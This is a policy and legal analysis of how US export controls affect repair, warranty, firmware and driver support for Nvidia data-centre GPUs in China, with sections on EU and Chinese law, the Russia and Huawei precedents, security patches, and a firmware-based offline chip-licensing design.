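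Because the prohibition depends on knowledge, putting a unit on a list has legal consequences for everyone who receives the list. A repair partner that has read a server's serial number on a list of diverted hardware can no longer honestly claim not to know that the server was diverted. Nvidia's policy is to refuse support for smuggled GPUs, and the law requires it to refuse once it knows they were smuggled. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

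General Prohibition Ten also gives companies an incentive not to find out whether a chip is involved in an export violation. BIS tells companies not to blind themselves to warning signs, but the rule doesn't require Nvidia to ask for a serial number before someone downloads a driver. The prohibition can enforce a cut-off effectively only if someone compiles a list of non-compliant chips and sends it to the companies that do the repairs.

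BIS reads the prohibition broadly. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach the prohibition, because they were probably designed or made for Huawei in violation of US rules. The prohibition also formally applies to a repair shop in Shenzhen that knowingly fixes smuggled H100s. But American officials can't easily punish a small Chinese business with no American assets, and repairing Nvidia GPUs isn't illegal in China, according to *China’s underground Nvidia chip repair industry booms amid US export bans*, Pakistan Today's reprint of a July 2025 Reuters report. So the prohibition mainly constrains companies that need American goods, customers or banks.

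BIS can license conduct that the general prohibitions would otherwise forbid, and section 764.5 of the EAR lets someone who has reported a violation ask BIS for permission to deal with the goods. A company that bought a diverted server in good faith could use this route to get support, but it would first have to identify the server to BIS.

BIS has also shown some leniency to data centres. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences for advanced chips even outside China. It added that, "until further notice", the guidance doesn't require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the EAR to stop using or servicing such chips. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, takes this to include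 data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence.

An operator can keep maintaining the servers it has, but the guidance doesn't create an exception for shipping a new GPU when a module fails. The supplier would still need a licence or the RPL licence exception, which requires that the original export was lawful. The guidance wouldn't protect a smuggler either, since a smuggler isn't otherwise following the EAR.

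### Three GPUs in China

The rules give quite different results for an A100 sold before the 2022 controls, an H200 sold under one of this year's licences, and a smuggled H100. The table covers cases where the owner isn't on the Entity List, the GPU isn't part of a supercomputer, and the supplier knows the GPU's history.

| Support | A100 sold before the controls | H200 under a current licence | Smuggled H100 |
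|---|---|---|---|
| A module to replace a failed one | Yes, if the first owner still has it | Yes, unless the licence rules it out | No |
| An update that only fixes bugs | Yes, for the first owner | Yes, for the licensed buyer | No |
| Controlled software with new functions | Only with a licence | Only with a licence | No |
| Spare modules to keep in China | Only with a licence | Only if BIS authorised spares | No |

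For the A100, the legal answer contradicts the widely repeated claim, reported by Reuters in July 2025, that Nvidia can't legally repair restricted products in China. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), which carries the same Reuters story, reports that US authorities banned sales of both the A100 and the H100 to China in September 2022, when the A100 had been on the market for over two years and the H100 hadn't yet launched.

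Many A100s therefore reached China legally. When BIS issued its rule the following month, it wrote that RPL and TSU cover both repairs and software updates for chips that reached their current location legally and are still used legally. Nvidia can therefore legally replace a failed module in a Chinese company's A100 server if the sale was lawful and the other conditions are met. Reuters' claim is too broad for the A100, and for the A800, H800 and H20, weaker chips that Nvidia also sold to China lawfully before later rules restricted them.

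The claim is still right about some A100s. Since October 2022, transferring an A100 from one owner to another within China has required a licence, just as importing one does. If a Chinese company bought a legally imported A100 from another Chinese company in 2024 without a licence, the sale broke US law. RPL doesn't cover servicing that GPU, and General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone who knows about the resale from servicing it. Nvidia is unlikely to learn of such a sale unless the new owner asks for support.

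How Nvidia sold the GPU also matters. If it arrived inside a complete server, a new module is part of that server and the ordinary conditions apply. If the owner bought the A100 as a separate card, replacing it looks more like replacing a whole product, which requires that the original was exported under a licence or authorisation "granted by BIS". Before the controls, most A100s needed no licence, so BIS granted none. TSU's provision on operating software expressly includes goods sent with no licence required, but RPL's provision on whole products doesn't. An exporter could argue that the card is still part of whatever server it sits in, and BIS's general statement supports that reading, but a cautious exporter would ask BIS first.

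If no exception fits, Nvidia can apply for a licence. In 2022 BIS would probably have refused, because it reviewed most such applications with a presumption of denial. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS has judged some applications for China case by case since 15 January 2026, and the H200 is an example of a chip eligible for this review. The A100 is much weaker, so it would presumably be eligible too.

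What the law allows for the H200 depends first on the terms of the export licence. RPL isn't available if BIS made it a condition that replacements need their own licence. A licence normally stays valid until it expires, but BIS can suspend it, revoke it or add conditions before then, according to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). A Chinese buyer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on H200s would want the licence to cover spares and repairs from the start, especially since 1,500 H200s could make a supercomputer.

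The right to repairs also depends on how the owner behaves afterwards. A Chinese cloud company that stops screening its remote users violates the conditions of the original authorisation and can no longer get parts under RPL. The January rule in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The rule refers to aggregate shipments, which could include replacements, but replacing a few failed modules is unlikely to change the total much.

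The smuggled H100 is a simpler case. It doesn't qualify for RPL or TSU because it wasn't exported lawfully, and General Prohibition Ten forbids servicing it. Almost all H100s in China were exported unlawfully, since the export ban came before the chip's launch and BIS was refusing most licences. Anyone in China who asks Nvidia to repair an H100 and can't produce a licence is therefore more or less admitting to a violation.

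### Warranties and second owners

A warranty is the most common reason a manufacturer owes anyone a repair. Nvidia's *Product Warranties* lists gaming cards, workstation cards and small computers such as the DGX Spark, but no data-centre GPUs. It tells most customers to contact their distributor or reseller first. Data-centre buyers generally have a warranty from the company that built their server, such as Dell or Supermicro, and that company has a supply contract with Nvidia. It therefore wouldn't be enough for Nvidia's own support staff to refuse service, because the owner's warranty claim is often against another company.

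Such warranties usually benefit the original purchaser. A second owner generally has a claim under them only if the terms allow a transfer or the seller assigned its rights. Otherwise, the second owner must seek a remedy from the seller. Most owners of diverted servers would therefore have no warranty claim even if export law did not apply. The front company that ordered the servers may have had valid warranties, but it obtained them by lying about where the servers would go, and it would have to present a server to enforce its warranty.

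If export law forbids a repair, it overrides the warranty. US courts won't order a company to commit a crime, and commercial contracts for this kind of equipment usually require the seller to perform only as export rules allow. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller isn't in breach if it fails to deliver because it is complying in good faith with a government regulation.

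None of this helps Nvidia or a server maker if it refuses support by mistake, or refuses to serve a lawful owner when RPL would allow it. The EAR permit that repair, so they don't excuse breaking a promise to do it. A wrongly listed customer with a valid warranty could sue, which is another reason to check the list carefully. Nvidia could reduce the risk by changing its contracts to let it suspend support while it investigates.

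### European rules on firmware and security updates

European Union law gives owners of servers and data storage products rights beyond those in their contracts. Regulation 2019/424, the ecodesign regulation for these products, requires the manufacturer to make the latest firmware available until at least eight years after it sells the last unit of a model. Security updates must be free. For other firmware, the duty starts two years after the model goes on sale, and the manufacturer can charge a fair and non-discriminatory price.

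The regulation covers many GPU servers but not GPUs sold on their own. It excludes servers with more than four processor sockets, but only sockets for central processors count, and an eight-GPU server usually has two. Servers with built-in accelerators are exempt from some of the energy-efficiency requirements but not from the duty to provide firmware. "Firmware" includes the programming of components, so it should include the GPUs' own firmware. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a rack such as the GB300 NVL72, which has 36 central processors.

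The duty applies to models sold in the EU, not to servers imported into China from elsewhere, but it could still weaken a cut-off. A manufacturer that meets the duty by posting firmware on an open website also makes it available to the owner of a smuggled server of the same model. The regulation does not obviously require open posting, so a manufacturer could ask for a serial number before allowing a download, provided that legitimate owners can still get the firmware.

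The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) is broader, covering nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It includes components sold separately, so a data-centre GPU and its driver both qualify. The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years. Updates are free unless the product was custom-made for a business that agreed otherwise. These duties apply to products that go on the EU market from 11 December 2027, so they won't cover today's H100s unless someone substantially modifies them. Only a duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents has applied since September 2026.

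Neither regulation makes an exception for American export law. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. It covers only the laws named in its annex, chiefly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so it doesn't forbid compliance with the EAR's chip controls.

US and EU law would conflict directly only if BIS listed a unit in Europe. Suppose it listed the GPUs in a Frankfurt data centre because the operator had breached the remote access rule. General Prohibition Ten would forbid the server maker from servicing them, while the ecodesign regulation would require it to make security firmware available for that model. The maker could argue that making the firmware available in general is enough, and that it need not supply it for any particular machine. This argument is untested with European regulators. BIS could avoid the conflict by authorising security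 fixes for listed units in the EU, with little downside, since such fixes don't make a GPU any faster.

### Repair and competition law

Few repair laws would help an owner who has been cut off from updates, parts and repairs. The EU's Right to Repair Directive, 2024/1799, has applied since 31 July 2026 and covers servers, but it gives rights only to consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A company running a data centre is therefore excluded. Most American repair laws are state laws about consumer electronics. A few, such as Minnesota's, also cover some business equipment, but no state can require a repair that federal export law forbids, and no state's repair law protects an owner in China.

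Competition law covers data-centre GPUs because it applies to almost any product. Companies can generally choose whom they deal with, but a dominant supplier has less freedom. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court let independent repair firms pursue a monopoly claim against Kodak, which had restricted the supply of parts for its photocopiers. In *Volvo v Veng* (1988), the EU's Court of Justice gave an arbitrary refusal to supply spare parts to independent repairers as an example of possible abuse. Both cases are relevant to Nvidia because of its share of the AI chip market and because nobody else sells its GPU modules.

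In the United States, Nvidia can easily defend a refusal that the EAR require, because it has no lawful alternative. In Europe, the usual defence of legal compulsion concerns European and national law, so Nvidia would more likely argue that its refusal was objectively justified. A refusal that goes further than the EAR require would be harder to defend in either place. If Nvidia cut off every independent repairer to stop smugglers getting parts, lawful owners would have to use Nvidia's own service, and a court might ask whether forcing them to do so was the real purpose.

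Nvidia has a more specific obligation in China. When China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying GPU accelerators to the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025 the regulator said a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in breach of the Anti-Monopoly Law. US export controls make it impossible for Nvidia to comply fully with the supply condition, but it isn't clear that a Chinese court would accept them as an excuse.

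### Disabling hardware that works

Computer-misuse laws deal with interference with a machine, so they don't apply when a supplier only withholds updates, parts or repairs. Withholding an update sends nothing to the owner's server. The laws could apply if the supplier sends an update that slows or stops a working GPU, because they cover data-centre GPUs like any other computer.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the availability of a system. A "protected computer" can be outside the country if its use affects American commerce or communications. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the national laws under EU Directive 2013/40 contain similar offences. Article 286 of China's Criminal Law sets a prison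 term of up to five years for disrupting a computer system, or longer in especially serious cases.

Whether disabling a chip is lawful would depend largely on whether the owner had authorised the change. Nvidia could write into its driver licence that it may disable a GPU used in breach of export rules, and argue that anyone who installs the driver has agreed. That argument would be stronger if the term were prominent. Hiding a loss of performance inside an ordinary update is risky. When Apple released software that slowed older iPhones to stop them shutting down unexpectedly, owners sued, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Apple agreed in 2020 to pay up to $500 million without admitting wrongdoing.

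Export law forbids Nvidia to service a smuggled GPU, under General Prohibition Ten, but doesn't authorise the company to disable it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by US government agencies. Nvidia would therefore be in a better legal position in the United States if it acted under a government order with a clear legal basis than if it acted alone, though the order would not protect it in a Chinese court.

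### China's laws against foreign sanctions

Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help to carry out, discriminatory restrictions that a foreign country imposes on Chinese citizens or organisations. Victims can sue to stop the conduct and for damages. The law isn't limited to particular goods, so it can cover GPUs, spare parts and updates. It is arguable whether an export control counts as a discriminatory restriction, but after BIS issued its May 2025 warning about Huawei's chips, China's Commerce Ministry said that anyone who carried out or helped to carry out the US measures might be breaking this law.

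The ministry also has blocking rules, issued in January 2021, that let it order companies in China not to comply with a particular foreign law and let a Chinese company sue someone who complies anyway. Unlike Article 12, these rules forbid nothing until the ministry issues an order.

China's Cybersecurity Law is less well known in this context but might apply more directly. It requires suppliers of network products to keep providing security maintenance for the period they have set or agreed with the customer. A company that bought H20 servers legally and then stopped receiving security updates would have a plausible claim. The owner of a smuggled H100 would have a weaker one, because Nvidia never agreed a support period with that owner.

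BIS doesn't accept a Chinese prohibition as a reason to service a smuggled GPU, and a Chinese court needn't accept the EAR as a reason to refuse. Nvidia has subsidiaries, staff and customers in China, so a judgment there could harm it, but the parent company would almost certainly follow US law because it could lose its right to export at all if it didn't. The dilemma is worse for a Chinese distributor or repair partner that holds a copy of the list. The owner of a listed unit can sue it in China if it refuses a repair, and BIS can cut off its supplies if it agrees.

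## Withholding firmware and driver updates

Nvidia can easily stop supplying software to a listed unit, but it has little control over whether the owner gets the same software from someone else, because an update is a file that anyone who has it can copy. A replacement for a broken GPU module, by contrast, has to be physically shipped.

### Where updates come from

Nvidia sells complete servers under the DGX name and distributes their firmware through its Enterprise Support Portal, which requires an account. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* describes a single archive with firmware for the GPU modules, switch chips, management controller, power supplies and drives. The installation tool comes from the same portal. However, Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* explains how to install firmware by sending standard commands to the management controller, so an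 owner who gets the archive elsewhere does not need the tool.

Other companies build most GPU servers and distribute the firmware for them. Dell offers H100 firmware on its support website, where owners following its *PowerEdge* guidance search by GPU model, without a serial number.

Drivers and programming libraries are even easier to get. Anyone can download Nvidia's data-centre driver from its website without an account, and Linux distributions such as Ubuntu carry copies. Microsoft distributes Nvidia's Windows drivers through its update catalogue. When someone installs PyTorch, the installer fetches the CUDA libraries from the Python Package Index, a public software archive. Chinese universities and cloud companies keep copies of that archive and of Ubuntu's, so most of these files would remain available even if Nvidia's website were blocked.

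The way to update the switches that link GPUs depends on the type of machine. In an eight-GPU server, one package updates the switch chips together with the GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps*. In a rack such as the GB200 NVL72, the switches sit in separate trays with their own operating system. Nvidia lists the update tools for those trays under document numbers from NVOnline, its portal for partners. A rack owner therefore has to find more files, which fewer people have.

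| Layer | Main distributor | Login or contract | What the owner misses without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Nvidia for DGX, otherwise the server maker | Account for DGX, varies elsewhere | Fixes for faults at start-up and in memory |
| Driver | Nvidia, Linux distributions | None | Security fixes, support for newer CUDA versions |
| Programming libraries | Nvidia, public archives | None | Faster routines, compatibility with new frameworks |
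| Switches linking GPUs | As for GPU firmware, or Nvidia's partner portal for racks | Usually an account | Fixes for faults in the links |
| Management controller | The server maker | Varies | Security fixes, more reliable monitoring |

Customers can also pay for Nvidia's GPU Expert Support, which covers modules from the H100 to the GB300, CUDA, and the library that passes data between GPUs, according to Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support Covered Products* (2025). Nvidia aims to respond within an hour to a fault that halts the customer's business. Under Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), the contract ends when the products pass to another party, so Nvidia can't withdraw this support from most owners of diverted servers, because they never had it.

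Recent H100 firmware releases suggest that an owner cut off from updates isn't missing much at present. The March 2026 release mostly fixed the management controller, which occasionally hung and produced too many fan and temperature messages. The next one, described in Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, contained no fixes for the GPUs or their switches. Nvidia has had four years to find the H100's worst faults, so owners of newer Blackwell systems, such as the B300, would probably miss more.

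### Signature checking

Signature checking is what stops a cut-off owner from writing replacement firmware. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations that include the H100 and B300, the check works as follows, according to Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*:

1. When the GPU powers on, a small security processor inside it starts from read-only code that nobody can change after manufacture.
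2. The driver tells this processor where to find the next piece of firmware. It also supplies a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file), a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor uses the public key and the hash to verify the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the firmware starts, then authenticates and launches the GPU's main firmware. If the check fails, the firmware doesn't run.

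Changing a single character in the file changes its hash, and only someone with Nvidia's private key can sign the new one. The owner also can't substitute their own key pair if the chip can independently recognise Nvidia's. Nvidia says that on its BlueField network cards, the start-up code compares a hash of the public key with a value stored in fuses, tiny links in the chip that the manufacturer burns permanently. Nvidia's GPUs presumably do something similar. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, mention a key fused onto the GPU and say that the hardware prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

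The signature check is a strong barrier to substitute firmware, but it doesn't help Nvidia disable a listed GPU. The signature shows that Nvidia made the file but doesn't identify the GPU's owner. The GPU can check it without connecting to Nvidia, so the firmware its owner installed in 2026 will still pass in 2036.

The GPU's main firmware also comes with the driver, which loads it each time the GPU starts, so an owner with a copy of the driver has that firmware too. Without Nvidia's help, a skilled owner could fix some faults in the part of the driver that runs on the host computer, but not faults in the signed firmware. Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules, and volunteers and companies are writing an open-source alternative called nova-core.

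### Rollback protection

A firmware file's signature remains valid even after someone finds a security hole in the file. Without another safeguard, an attacker could install an old signed version and exploit the hole. Rollback protection prevents this by recording a minimum version in the chip and blocking any older firmware from running.

Nvidia describes one form of the mechanism, which it calls ratcheting, in its documentation for automotive chips. The chip stores the minimum acceptable level in fuses. After a suitable update, the start-up code burns more fuses to raise that level if the voltage and temperature are right. If they aren't, the chip starts anyway and tries again the next time it starts. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so the minimum can only go up.

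Data-centre products vary more in whether they allow firmware downgrades. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that customers who use the H100 generation's confidential-computing features cannot go back from firmware version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. But Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter on forcing a firmware downgrade, so at least some components accept older versions.

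Either way, the minimum rises only when the owner installs a newer version, so a listed unit that never receives an update keeps its old minimum and its old firmware. Refusing updates might help an owner who wants to defeat controls in the chip, because any flaw that lets them do so will stay unpatched.

### What the owner loses, and when

On the day of the cut-off, the owner loses access to Nvidia's engineers and to fixes for faults that already affect the machine. This can be expensive during a large cluster's first months, when operators are still working out why jobs crash. The owner of a stable cluster may not notice the loss for a while.

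On 31 July 2023, Nvidia ended fixes, security updates, support and downloads for an old server program that manages licences for shared GPUs. Nvidia says installed copies still work in read-only mode, so customers can keep running the program but can't change its settings as before.

An unfixed fault does the most harm when it affects something the owner can't avoid. Version 1.6.0 of the H100 generation's firmware had a fault that could make a GPU disappear from the server during start-up, and Nvidia told customers to use 1.7.0 instead. The fault arises only in a mode that protects confidential data, so an owner stuck on 1.6.0 could avoid it by turning that mode off.

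A server without driver updates would take longer to lose support for new programs. New CUDA versions need sufficiently recent drivers, but programs built for one major version generally run on any driver from the same major version, with some features missing. Nvidia released CUDA 11 in 2020, CUDA 12 in 2022 and CUDA 13 in 2025. PyTorch's developers kept offering builds for CUDA 11 until 2025, more than two years after CUDA 12 appeared. If that pattern holds, a server with a driver from 2026 could run new versions of PyTorch until about 2030. After that, the owner could keep using an older version or adapt a newer one, which takes programmers' time but doesn't require a new GPU.

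Mismatches with replacement parts are harder to predict. Nvidia updates a board's GPUs and switches as a set, but a second-hand module comes with whatever firmware version its last owner installed. A technician would normally fix a mismatch by installing one package across the whole board. Without that package, they may have to look for a module that already matches, especially if rollback protection prevents them from downgrading the newer firmware.

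Repairs can also cause mismatches. Nvidia fixes some H100-generation GPUs by permanently disabling faulty HBM channels. The GPU then works normally, but the repair changes measurements that attestation relies on. According to Nvidia, this can make attestation fail with drivers from r550.0 to r550.90.12. Someone who puts such a GPU into a server with one of these drivers needs a newer driver if they want attestation to work, but the owner of a smuggled server probably doesn't want that.

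### Why refusing by serial number is hard

Nvidia doesn't make a separate update for each GPU. The H100 and H200 boards in DGX servers share a single package, and its file name identifies only the type of board. If Nvidia closes a listed owner's account, the owner can get the same package from any customer whose account is still open.

A release can leak even if very few customers are dishonest. Suppose 1,000 customers can download it and each independently has a 0.1% chance of passing it on. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 customers, it is over 99%. One leaked copy can then update every listed unit of that model, whereas each smuggled spare part repairs only one server.

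Some customers are also likely to have a far higher than 0.1% chance of passing on the firmware. A front company willing to ship whole servers to China would presumably send a file too. The recipient can even install firmware from a stranger with little fear of tampering, because the GPU's signature check would reject an altered copy.

Files can also get out through server makers and their repair partners. If Nvidia gave these companies the list of serial numbers and told them to check it before each download, they could stop a careless owner who enters the server's real serial number. But an owner who knew about the check could enter the serial number of a compliant server.

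### Tying updates to particular owners or units

Account checks are the cheapest way to make this harder, and Nvidia's terms already provide for most of what they require. To receive GPU Expert Support, customers must register their products and, where applicable, the installation address. Nvidia can suspend accounts that contain false information. Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) also require a yearly inventory audit and let Nvidia inspect the site. The purpose is billing, but Nvidia would also need an inventory that matches serial numbers to addresses to carry out a cut-off.

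The burden on honest customers is moderate. They must provide the inventory information within 15 days of the end of each year, and must pay for the audit if it finds that they underpaid by more than 5%. Large cloud companies have staff for this, but a university with four servers might not. The burden is heavier for lawful second owners because the contracts don't transfer. Account checks control who may download a file but not what happens to it afterwards. Nvidia could give each customer a slightly different signed copy to trace leaks, which might deter established companies but not a front company that expects to disappear.

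Encrypting each update for a single device would be much stronger. The GPU would first send an attestation to Nvidia. If the unit wasn't on the list, Nvidia would return an update that only a secret key inside that GPU could unlock, so a copy would be useless on any other unit. Apple has long used a related method for iPhones. Its server signs an update for one phone after receiving that phone's identifier and a fresh random number.

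Nvidia can't fully add this to GPUs it has already sold, because their read-only start-up code will continue to accept ordinary signed firmware unless rollback protection excludes it. Nvidia could release a version that requires device-specific files from then on, but smugglers would not install it. Encryption would not protect the libraries either, because they run on a computer the owner controls. It could protect the driver indirectly, since the driver has to load firmware into the GPU at every start.

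Compliant owners would find updates harder to install. An operator with 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 files or keys instead of one package, and a new key each time a technician swapped a module. Staff at sites without an internet connection would have to carry attestations out and updates back in. If Nvidia's service failed on the day an urgent security fix came out, nobody could install it.

Under online activation, the file is the same for everyone but doesn't work until the GPU or driver has contacted Nvidia. This is simpler to distribute, but the check has to be in the signed firmware because an owner could remove it from ordinary host software. Banks, laboratories and defence contractors that keep their servers offline would object most. Nvidia would also learn when and roughly where each customer installed a GPU, which some customers would regard as surveillance. If activation had to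 be renewed after it expired, it would become a form of offline licensing.

For the H100s and B300s already in China, only the account checks are practical. These checks would stop Nvidia and its partners from serving listed owners directly, which is worth doing for legal reasons, but they wouldn't keep the files from those owners for long.

### Russia, 2022 to 2024

Nvidia does not appear to have restricted driver downloads in Russia in 2022, even as it withdrew from the country. It suspended sales in March and announced in October that it was ceasing all activities there, according to Leave Russia, a database that tracks foreign companies' exits. Nvidia's *Download Drivers* (2022) lists a security driver for its gaming cards, published that December with a Russian-language version. Such a release would be odd during a deliberate block, but it doesn't prove that people in Russia could download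 the driver, since Russian speakers live elsewhere too.

Around the beginning of July 2022, Nvidia stopped selling and renewing Russian companies' licences for GRID, software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU. Andreikovets reports in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* that a server with two Nvidia cards could serve eight cloud-gaming customers at once with a licence, but only two without one. Prices for cloud gaming began to rise.

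Nvidia didn't block licences that customers had already bought, according to Tech Beastz's *Sberbank and Yandex may start having problems. Nvidia's reason* (2022), which summarises reporting by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Yandex and the telecoms company MTS had supercomputers built on Nvidia's A100 and DGX-2 systems. Yandex said its machine was operating as usual, and MTS said Nvidia's decision wouldn't affect its own. So refusing renewals cut some servers' capabilities by three quarters, but large AI machines that didn't depend on the licences kept working.

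On 23 October 2024, users in Russia and Belarus found that a firewall message blocked them from downloading drivers through Nvidia's website and desktop application. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (Volokita, 2024) reported that they could get around the block with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country. Downloads worked again by the next day, and *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (www1.ru, 2024) attributed the failure to a presumed technical error. Even if the block was accidental, it showed that a very common workaround could defeat a block on two countries within hours.

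Nvidia hardware also kept reaching Russia despite sanctions, with at least 300 companies sending products worth $108 million, according to Morales (2026). A buyer with that many possible chip suppliers is unlikely to have trouble getting a driver.

### The Huawei licence, 2019 to 2020

The US government managed a software cut-off more deliberately with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, which would have stopped American companies such as Google from supplying updates for its existing phones. Within days BIS issued a 90-day temporary general licence. It allowed updates and patches for handsets publicly available by 16 May, according to the licence text quoted in *Huawei can keep sending software updates to phones for three months*, a copy of a report by The Verge. The licence also covered maintenance of existing Huawei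 networks.

BIS extended the licence repeatedly, first to 18 November 2019 (Winston & Strawn, 2019). The last extension, published on 18 May 2020, ran to 13 August 2020 (Visual Compliance, 2020). Customers therefore had almost 15 months instead of 90 days. After that, BIS kept only a permanent authorisation for cybersecurity and vulnerability research, which Davis Polk's *Commerce Department Further Clamps Down on Huawei* (2020) describes as very narrow.

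Huawei's phones kept working after its temporary US licence expired. HotHardware expected Google's software on them to stop receiving updates, leaving them more exposed to later attacks (*Huawei's Temporary General License Expires Putting Future Android Phone Updates In Jeopardy*). Engadget reported that phones without Google's services could still receive updates, and Huawei said there would be "no impact on existing devices" (Ker, 2020, *Huawei responds to expiration of U.S. temporary licence*).

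Huawei was in a better position than the owner of a smuggled GPU. Much of Android is open source, and Huawei controlled the rest of the software on its phones, so it could write its own updates, whereas only Nvidia can sign firmware for an H100. However, BIS could identify eligible Huawei products by model and release date, without tracing individual phones. The licence is more useful as a precedent for how to treat existing users. For over a year, BIS allowed support that kept old equipment safe while restricting support that helped Huawei sell new equipment.

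### Security patches

The strongest case for making the same distinction with GPUs is that unpatched machines can endanger people other than their owners. On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, disclosed that an attacker had broken in through flaws in an Nvidia GPU driver. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), the attacker got into containers, which are isolated compartments for running programs, and then reached at least one hypervisor, the software that separates customers' virtual machines from one another. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026) reported that NHN Cloud found malware and that some customers' virtual servers showed signs of communication with outside addresses.

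It isn't clear that an update would have prevented this. Nvidia had disclosed five serious driver flaws on 30 September, two months before the first recorded intrusion attempt, but NHN Cloud hasn't said whether the attacker used any of them. It also hasn't said which driver version it was running, as KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out. The breach does show that a fault in a GPU driver can expose other tenants of a shared machine, including those who have no say in when the operator updates the driver.

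A Chinese cloud company that rents out listed GPUs would expose its customers in the same way, and some of them won't know that the chips are smuggled. Attackers could also use a compromised server to attack others. An unfixed security flaw in the management controller is particularly serious because the controller can control the machine even when the main operating system is off. Nvidia has included security fixes for that controller in its DGX H100 updates since 2023.

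The danger grows after Nvidia releases a fix to everyone else, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the driver to work out how to exploit machines that still run the old one. An owner who looks for the patched driver on unofficial websites may install malware instead, since the GPU's signature check doesn't protect the rest of the server.

Withholding patches might still reduce the income from smuggled GPUs, because cloud customers might avoid an operator that can't secure its servers. A government might also welcome weaknesses in a rival's military or intelligence systems. But the most sensitive users can keep their clusters off the internet, and determined owners can get the public driver anyway, so withholding patches would disproportionately expose careless operators and their customers. An intruder who took over a few hundred H100s might also put them to more dangerous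 use than the original owner would.

Leaving security fixes available while refusing engineering help and new functions would therefore give up little. Nvidia has shown with ordinary PCs that it can separate security fixes from other driver updates. It ended full driver support for Windows 10 in October 2026 but plans to issue critical security updates every three months until October 2029, according to InternetUA's *NVIDIA припиняє повну підтримку Windows 10* (2026). A similar security-only driver for data-centre GPUs would add to Nvidia's testing work. BIS would also have to authorise it for listed units, because General Prohibition Ten otherwise forbids Nvidia from knowingly supplying even a bug fix. Each server maker would have to supply the fixes for the management controller under the same authorisation.

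## Making a chip stop unless its licence is renewed

A GPU whose owner can no longer get updates may run for years on the software it already has. Offline licensing would shorten that to days or weeks by making the chip stop working unless its licence is renewed. The licence here is a small file that a regulator signs, not the export licence that BIS grants to a seller.

RAND and the Center for a New American Security, two American think tanks, proposed the idea for AI chips in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then described a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

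### Petrie's firmware design

Each licence contains a licence number, the identifier of the one chip it is for, and the number of clock cycles that chip may run. The regulator signs the licence with its private key. A clock cycle is the basic time step of a chip's work, and an H100 can run roughly 1.7 billion per second. Petrie uses cycles because every AI chip can already count them, and because the total closely tracks how long the chip is in use, which is easy to write rules around.

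The chip would work as follows:

1. When it starts, it verifies its firmware in the usual way and then looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its usage meter and runs normally.
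4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it shows an error message and refuses to compute.

These checks prevent an owner from copying a licence to other chips, using it twice or forging a new one. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so replacing that key would invalidate Nvidia's signature on the firmware.

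To get licences, the owner collects their chips' identifiers, sends them to the regulator (by email, in the simplest version) and copies the licences back. Petrie would let the manufacturer distribute the licences from its existing servers but not decide who gets them, since a chip company might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity.

The design requires firmware verification, rollback protection and memory the owner can't rewrite, to hold the chip's identifier and the record of used licences. Attestation would help the regulator confirm that a chip runs the right firmware. Duplicate meters and packaging that shows tampering would also help, but the lock could work without them. Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has the essential features, although the brief doesn't include the amount of free secure memory.

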